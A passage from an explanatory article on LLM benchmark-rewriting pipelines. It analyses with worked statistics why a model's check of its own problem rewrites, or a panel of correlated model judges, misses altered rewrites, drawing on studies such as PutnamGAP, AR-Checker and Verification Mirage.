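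Requiring several favourable verdicts, as RePro does, would help if the runs made unrelated mistakes. Three such runs would cut the altered share from 55% to about 10%. Barkallah and colleagues use the same rule for proofs, and have the model restructure the proof again for each run to make the runs less alike.

### Retrying until something passes

Many pipelines request another rewrite after a rejection. If the attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change the altered share for any one problem, because the first attempt to pass still has a 55% chance of being altered. Retrying does change the mix of problems, because it keeps all the hard problems in the test, when more than half of them would otherwise drop out.

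Take a test of 1,000 problems, 900 of them easy to rewrite (5% of attempts altered) and 100 hard (80% altered). The judge again misses 30% of altered rewrites and rejects 2% of faithful ones:

| | Rewrites kept | Altered | Altered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 895 | 37 or 38 | 4.2% |
| Retry until one passes | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

After retries, 55 of the 69 altered rewrites are in the hard tenth of the test. If those problems are also hard to solve, the faults will be concentrated in the problems on which strong models differ most, and the overall figure of 6.9% will not show this.

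The rewriter may be unable to preserve some problems, for instance because a rule makes no sense in the new setting. Every attempt is then altered, so retrying only gives the judge more chances to pass an altered version by mistake. A judge that misses one altered rewrite in ten will pass at least one of ten such attempts about 65% of the time.

Dropping the hard problems would avoid these faults but make the test easier. A pipeline can instead record how many attempts each problem took and have a person check the rewrites that needed more than one. In the example, 105 rewrites did, and checking only those would uncover at most 32 of the 69 altered rewrites.

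### A loop that stops when the model fails

Some pipelines keep rewriting a problem until the model under test gets it wrong. *Automatic Robustness Stress Testing of LLMs as Mathematical Problem Solvers* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline, called AR-Checker in the first version of the paper and MaSTer in a later one. It starts from problems that the model under test has answered correctly.

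The rewriter sees the problem and its answer, and has to make other models likelier to fail while keeping the "core meaning" and the answer. The target then attempts the rewrite. A third model, the verifier, receives the original problem, its answer key, the rewrite and the target's response. It compares the two problems, then the response with the key, and returns one of four letters:

| | Target's answer matches the key | Target's answer differs |
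|---|---|---|
| Core meaning unchanged | C | D |
| Core meaning altered | B | A |

The rewriter sees the verdict and tries again. Five such conversations run in parallel, each with up to three rounds, and all of them stop at the first D. The rewriter can therefore produce up to 15 rewrites of a problem, and a single D counts as a failure for the target.

In one published example, Marie pays $50 for a chicken meal, milk, apples and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each, and the solver must find how many boxes she ordered, which is two. The first rewrite only reorders the items, the target answers correctly, and the verdict is C. The second adds $1 worth of water and a $2 discount, which don't cancel out, so the answer is no longer two and the verifier correctly returns A. In the third, Marie picks up three bottles of water but returns them before paying. The answer is still two, but the target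 counts the water and gets it wrong, so the verdict is D.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was both rewriter and verifier in the main experiments, and GPT-5 was both for problems from AIME 2025. (The next section covers the risks of using one model for both roles.) The verifier is prompted to judge whether the core meaning has changed "due to added distracting information". This wording directs attention to additions like the discount, and nothing in the prompt mentions dropped conditions.

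Three graduate-level annotators checked samples of the rewrites that had received a D, deciding by majority vote whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning and answer and whether the target's response was really wrong. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the verifier, 98% of 150 passed, compared with 90.67% for GPT-4o-mini. In a further check of the Qwen verifier, 59 of 60 rewrites from GSM8K and 58 of 60 from MATH-500 were valid. The combined fault rate was 2.5%, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

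These are good results, but they cover only the rewrites that the verifier accepted, so they don't show the share of problem-altering rewrites that it caught. Hou, Xiao and colleagues also don't report a human check of the GPT-5 runs, where the problems are much harder to compare.

Like Sayeedi and colleagues' search, the loop favours rewrites that change the answer, because a target that solves them correctly no longer matches the key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites change the answer and the verifier misses ten of them. If a weak target fails half of the 900 faithful rewrites, that adds 450 genuine failures, and only about 2% of the D verdicts are wrong. If a strong target fails 5% of them, that adds only 45, and 18% of the verdicts are wrong. The targets in the main experiments had 1 to 8 billion parameters and often failed, so the low fault rate may not hold for stronger models.

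With these assumed rates, even a target that never made a mistake would sometimes seem to fail. Each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an altered problem that the verifier misses, so the chance of at least one false D over 15 attempts is about 14%. If the verifier missed only 5% of altered rewrites, that chance would still be about 7%. For comparison, Hou, Xiao and colleagues tested targets on GSM8K with the Qwen rewriter, and the stronger targets, which had 27 to 72 billion parameters, failed on 22 to 27% of problems.

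They argue that verifier errors can only make models look more robust than they are, because a wrongly rejected rewrite hides a real failure. False rejections do have this effect, but false acceptances, which accumulate with every attempt, make models look less robust than they are.

Repeated attempts also give the target model more chances to fail. When Hou, Xiao and colleagues sampled LLaMA-3.2-1B as many times as the loop does, but without rewriting the problems, it failed at least once on 68% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 94% in the loop. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 39% and 62%. Rewriting clearly increases failures, but the gap between the two figures measures its effect better than the loop's failure rate does. That gap still includes failures on any rewrites that altered the problem and got past the verifier.

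## Why a model's check of its own rewrite falls short

RePro, CombEval and AR-Checker each use one model both to rewrite problems and, later, to judge the rewrites. This check is useful because a fresh copy of the model has no record of writing the text. If the rewrite omits the rule about Ann and Ben, a copy that compares the two problems will usually catch the omission. The check is much weaker against errors that come from how the model interprets a problem.

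Take the earlier rewrite about five books on a shelf, two of them identical, whose answer is 36 instead of 72. Suppose a model tends to count identical objects as different. The argument against letting it check its own rewrite has three steps:

1. The misreading that produces the altered rewrite also makes it look right. The model replaces Ann and Ben with identical books because it treats the two problems as the same. When it checks the result, it counts the arrangements in the same way, gets 72 and finds that the answers match.
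2. Repeated queries tend to repeat the misreading, because every copy of the model has had the same training.
3. Agreement among the copies is therefore weak evidence about the faults they share. Five favourable verdicts make it unlikely that the rewriter dropped a rule by accident. On whether identical books count as different, they are hardly better than one.

A model can give the same wrong verdict repeatedly. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash vote 16 to 20 times on which of two versions of a web page had done better with real customers. In one set of 109 tests, the votes were unanimous for 33. An earlier run had included 31 of those tests and produced the same verdicts. Yet only 75.8% of the 33 unanimous verdicts were right, while always choosing the newer version would have been right 93.9% of the time. Predicting customers' behavior is much harder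 than comparing two word problems, so the error rate doesn't carry over, but consistent votes don't guarantee a correct verdict on word problems either.

### Leniency and self-preference

A model may also accept its own faulty rewrites because it accepts many faulty rewrites, whoever wrote them. Or it may score a text higher because the wording resembles what the model would have written.

These causes need different remedies. A stricter prompt may reduce leniency, and rewording the text before the check may reduce self-preference, but neither corrects a misreading.

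To tell whether a model is lenient in general or only toward its own work, an evaluator can have several models check one another's altered rewrites. A model that accepts 40% of its own and 40% of the others' is lenient in general, but if it accepts only 10% of the others', the cause is specific to its own work. Another model could then reword the rewrites without changing their content. A fall in acceptance would suggest self-preference, because a misreading would persist under the new wording.

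*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgments of the same responses, so preferring its own response doesn't count as bias when that response is better. The bias was often modest, such as 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on German-to-English translations when the alternative came from Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models were less biased. Shared mistakes seem to follow a different pattern, since several studies described below find that more accurate models make more strongly correlated mistakes.

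### PutnamGAP's kernel rewrites

PutnamGAP is a useful case because Hao and colleagues calculated how reliable their same-model check should be. Besides renaming variables, they made one "kernel rewrite" of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems, which keeps the plan of the proof but changes the mathematics, including the answer.

In a small trial on problems from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote a problem that asks for the smallest positive *n* such that 617*n* and 943*n* leave the same remainder when divided by 18. Their difference, 326*n*, must be a multiple of 18, so 163*n* must be a multiple of 9. Since 163 and 9 have no common factor, *n* is 9. The rewrite uses 73*n* and 293*n*, with remainders on division by 24. The same steps now lead to a different answer, because 220*n* must be a multiple of 24, so 55*n* must be a multiple of 6, and *n* is 6.

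For the Putnam problems, OpenAI's o3 performs every stage:

- It breaks the official solution into a network of intermediate claims.
- It describes each step in general terms, such as "eliminate one variable".
- It replaces one of the starting objects, within limits that the problem's own inequalities allow.
- It carries the change through the proof, one step at a time.
- It writes a problem to fit the new proof.

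Five copies of o3 then judge the result. Each receives the original problem and its solution, the general plan, the replacement, the new problem and the new proof. It must check that every step follows the plan, that the proof is valid, that the new problem has a unique answer matching the proof, and that the problem has really changed.

If any judge objects, the pipeline applies a correction suggested by o3 and the judges start again. A rewrite passes only when all five judges accept it in two consecutive rounds. The loop can run for up to 15 rounds.

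### The bound and its assumption

Suppose the chance that one judge accepts a flawed rewrite is ε. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten verdicts in two consecutive rounds are wrong is ε¹⁰. Fifteen rounds contain 14 pairs of consecutive rounds, so the chance that a flawed rewrite gets through is at most 14ε¹⁰. Hao and colleagues set ε to 0.04:

14 × 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³

They report this as less than 10⁻¹⁰, and state that it assumes independent judges.

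The figure of 0.04 is itself doubtful. It comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, which found that one had been wrongly rejected. But the bound depends on the rate of false acceptance, not false rejection. To estimate that rate, the auditors would have had to take rewrites known to be flawed and count how many a single judge accepted. One error in 25 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

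Even 18% would still give a bound of about one in two million if the judges were independent. That assumption matters far more, because the ten small probabilities can be multiplied together only if it holds.

We can relax the assumption that all faults are equally likely to be missed by giving each fault its own probability *p* that a judge misses it. An arithmetic slip might have a *p* near zero, while a fault that comes from o3's own misreading might have a *p* near one. The chance that ten judges all miss a randomly chosen fault is then the average of *p*¹⁰. This can be far larger than the tenth power of the average *p*, because the few faults that nearly every judge misses account for most of the average of *p*¹⁰.

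The beta-binomial model is a standard way to do this calculation. It needs the average chance of a miss, μ, and the correlation between two judgments of the same item, ρ. The probability that all *n* judgments miss the fault is the product, for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, of

(μ(1 − ρ) + *i*ρ) / (1 − ρ + *i*ρ)

With μ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.5, the ten factors are

0.04 × 1.04/2 × 2.04/3 × … × 9.04/10 ≈ 0.0045

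So all ten judgments miss about one fault in 220. Under independence the figure is 10⁻¹⁴, or about 400 billion times smaller.

Each factor after the first is the probability that the next judge misses a fault that all the earlier judges missed. The first judge misses 4% of faults. The second misses 52% of those, and the tenth misses 90% of the faults that the first nine missed. A fault that nine judges have missed is probably one that the model can't detect.

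The value 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for o3's judgments of Putnam rewrites. Other values give very different results:

| Correlation between judgments | All five miss the fault | All ten miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 95 trillion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 220 |
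| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 47 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second round of five judges catches only about half of the faults the first round missed. It would catch nearly all of them if the judges were independent.

Dooskin estimates that 16 votes by Gemini 3 Flash in the web-page experiment carried as much information as about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. This is only a rough guide to what is plausible for misses of real faults, because it describes votes in general. The correlation between misses could be higher or lower.

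PutnamGAP may still contain few errors. If 100 of the first drafts had been flawed and the judges missed 0.45% of them, on average fewer than one would have got through. More would get through if a single judge missed more than 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted at least 21% of the wrong Lean statements that Mei and Douglas showed it. If judges missed 20% of faults on average, with the same correlation, about 3.4% of faults would get past all ten judgments.

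### Repairs and the audit

Of the 1,051 first drafts, 987 received ten favourable verdicts in a row. The judges rejected the other 64 (6.1%) in at least one round, so they don't approve everything. They eventually accepted all 64 after repair, but that doesn't prove the repairs worked, because o3 suggested each correction and copies of o3 then approved it.

The high pass rate is also ambiguous. Nearly all the drafts may have been sound, or the judges may have missed the rewriter's errors. When Hao and colleagues tested o3 as a solver, it solved 51.5% of the originals and 38.6% of the kernel rewrites. Adapting a correct solution is easier than finding one, so o3 could still have a high success rate at rewriting, but verdicts from copies of o3 can't establish that it does.

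A manual audit of 10% of the accepted rewrites, about 105, is better evidence. It found no substantive error, so by the rule of three the true error rate is probably below about 3%, or some 30 rewrites in the whole set. This is reassuring, but it is far from enough to confirm a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, and the estimate assumes that the auditors would have recognized a subtle fault in a Putnam proof.

Faults at that rate would not overturn the benchmark's main result. The median model lost 10.3 points on the kernel rewrites, and a 3% fault rate could explain at most three of those points. Extra difficulty probably accounts for more of the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the two versions of every problem and rated 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder than their originals. On the 537 it rated equally hard, accuracy fell by an average of only 3.4 points.

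Hao and colleagues list the use of judges from a single model family as a limitation. They suggest panels that combine language models with symbolic checkers such as Lean and SMT solvers.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The main defence of the same-model check is that judging is easier than solving. A solver has to find a proof from the problem alone, while a judge only has to compare the original problem, its reference solution, the new problem and a finished proof. Hao and colleagues conclude that a model can reliably judge problems it couldn't solve, and that the design of the check matters more than the ability of any one model.

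This argument works well for faults within the proof. For the rewrite with 73*n* and 293*n*, a judge can substitute *n* = 6, find that both numbers leave a remainder of 6, and then try the five smaller values. A wrong calculation, an unjustified step or an answer that doesn't match the proof should be much easier to spot when everything is written out. The reference solution also helps a judge see where the new proof departs from the plan.

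It helps less with faults in how the text relates to the proof, as the kernel rewrite of the buoy problem shows. The original buoy is a cylinder with two cones, and its best ratio of height to radius is about 0.89. The rewrite has one shorter cone and gives a ratio of about 1.55. The algebra confirms 1.55 if the coating covers the cylinder's flat end as well as its side and the cone, but gives about 0.84 if the flat end is left bare. The answer depends on whether the problem's text makes clear which surfaces are coated.

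An ambiguous sentence may seem clear to a judge that has the finished proof, because the proof shows that the flat end counts. The model being tested has only the sentence. Extra information can hide an ambiguity from a human reviewer in the same way.

This defence is weaker when the rewriter changes only the wording. There is usually no new proof to check, so the judge only has to decide whether the two texts mean the same thing, which the rewriter already had to decide when it chose the new words. This may still be easy for short problems, but a model that misread "twice as many again" while rewriting may well make the same mistake when checking.

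Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much checking helps when models solve problems. They had 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters solve and check problems from nine collections, including Sudoku puzzles, GSM8K and AIME. They defined a checker's gain as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the share of all solutions that were correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

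Checking produced larger gains in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, which supports the view that some work is easier to check than to do. But the gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of another model from the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

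Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models have often checked their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If newer models have already checked their work, the remaining errors are mostly ones they couldn't catch, and another check by the same model will add little. The same might be true of a newer model that reviews its rewrite before returning it, but the experiment tested only solutions.

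### Models that accept their own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate a model's leniency as a judge from its tendency to repeat, when checking, the mistakes it made when answering. It studied six open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Each model first answered the questions, then judged in a fresh session whether the answers were correct.

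On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To find out how much of this was leniency, the team had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. A statistical analysis accounted for some models accepting more answers than others and some making more convincing errors.

All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had written it themselves. The odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own wrong answers as for comparable ones written by others. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

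A model's bias toward its own wording could produce the same pattern. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. The model had no earlier wording to be biased toward, so it seems to have misread the image the same way twice. Some repeats would happen by chance, because a question may have only a few plausible answers.

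The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to rewritten problems. The models were small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and reading a scan is a different skill from comparing two texts. In the team's tests, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical questions than on general ones. A checker of rewrites can also compare the rewrite with the original, while these models had no correct answer to compare with. But the mechanism does carry over. If checking means repeating the same interpretation, a model can repeat its error even without seeing or recognizing its earlier answer.

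Feedback made matters worse. When each model used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five turns, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted, and at most 6% ended up correct. PutnamGAP's repair loop uses much better information, but it also relies on a model to flag its own mistakes.

The study also found a way to improve a same-model check. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a narrow question about which detail in the image would decide between them. A fresh session responds to that question without seeing either answer, and the model keeps the original answer only if the response supports it. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method.

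A checker of rewrites could use this idea for the identical books. It could ask a fresh copy of the model, without showing it either problem, whether swapping two identical books on a shelf gives a new arrangement. A model that miscounts in a long problem may still answer this correctly. If it doesn't, or if nobody thinks to ask, the fault remains.

### What a second model adds

A different model is not automatically an independent checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a share

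*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of the rewrites that change the solutions, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both will miss about 3.3%, and with a correlation of 0.56, about 6%. A second model can therefore still catch a useful share of the faults the first one misses, but far fewer than if their errors were unrelated.

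Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its reverse. As checkers, they used both the models' written answers and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between checkers from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, and depended heavily on the checkers' own accuracy. An evaluator should therefore measure a candidate checker's errors on altered rewrites rather than choose it by developer.

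They also used the opposite claims to detect errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both claims in a pair must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The same method could work for rewrites, with one prompt asking whether two problems are equivalent and another asking whether they differ. But a model that consistently treats identical books as different will answer "equivalent" to the first prompt and "no" to the second. These answers don't contradict each other, so the error stays hidden. In the experiments, 22% to 70% of the errors shared by the models' written answers produced no such contradiction.

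Other studies convert the correlation into a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The results are low even for large panels:

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Choose the better of two responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
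| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | The same | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | The same | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families | Decide how one sentence relates to another | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The first three rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), and the last comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026).

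The nine-judge panel had the task closest to checking rewrites. The judges had to say whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli found that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

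Leading models are more accurate but can share more of their errors. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges studied by Hossain and colleagues were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models agree with each other more often on wrong answers. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

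Having several models vote doesn't solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

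Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. A weak checker may catch a fault that the strong ones miss, but if it has a veto, it will also reject many faithful rewrites.

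Their results include some evidence for same-model checks. The ten judges in the first row include every model under two different prompts. Errors were less correlated within a family than across families by 0.08 on one dataset, but more correlated by 0.19 on another. So a different prompt can sometimes change which mistakes a model makes, but PutnamGAP's judges all receive the same prompt. Different training alone does not guarantee different mistakes either. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

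People share mistakes too. Dooskin had 15 experts predict the results of the web-page tests, and their votes were equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes. A human reviewer is useful because people tend to misread problems differently from models, but several reviewers with the same training may miss the same fault.

### No direct comparison on rewrites

No published study seems to compare how many altered rewrites pass a same-model check with how many pass an independent one. The evidence above concerns answers, preferences and factual claims, so applying it to rewrites is an inference.

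The nearest test is *PTEB*, which paraphrases the texts in a benchmark each time someone runs it. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, chose the open model Gemma 3 both to write paraphrases and to rate how close their meaning was to the original, on a scale from 0 to 5. To test for bias, they had three other models rate the same paraphrases:

| Judge of Gemma's paraphrases | Average rating |
|---|---|
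| Gemma 3 (the rewriter) | 4.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.22 |

Gemma rated its own paraphrases lower on average than two of the three outside raters did, which is some evidence that it doesn't generally favor its own work. It also rated paraphrases by GPT-OSS and Qwen slightly higher than its own, though theirs stayed closer to the original wording. However, an average can't show whether Gemma overlooked the paraphrases that changed the meaning. If 5% of its paraphrases had lost an important condition and Gemma rated each of those one point too high, its average would rise by only 0.05.

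Two earlier cases are suggestive, but neither isolates the effect of using a different model as the checker. In Faghih and colleagues' study, an extra check by GPT-5 roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability, but GPT-5 is both a different model and a stronger one, so either property could explain the improvement. Sayeedi and colleagues chose a verifier from another provider to avoid self-preference, and some unfaithful statements still got through. They had no same-model check for comparison, so their result shows only that using a different provider doesn't remove every fault.

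A direct test could follow the design of Jin and colleagues. Several models would each rewrite the same problems, people would identify the altered rewrites, and every model would then judge all of them. Finding enough altered rewrites would take the most work. If 5% of a model's rewrites are altered, people would have to read about 2,000 to find 100. Planting faults by hand would take less work, but it wouldn't be a direct test, because a planted fault doesn't come from the checker's own misreading.
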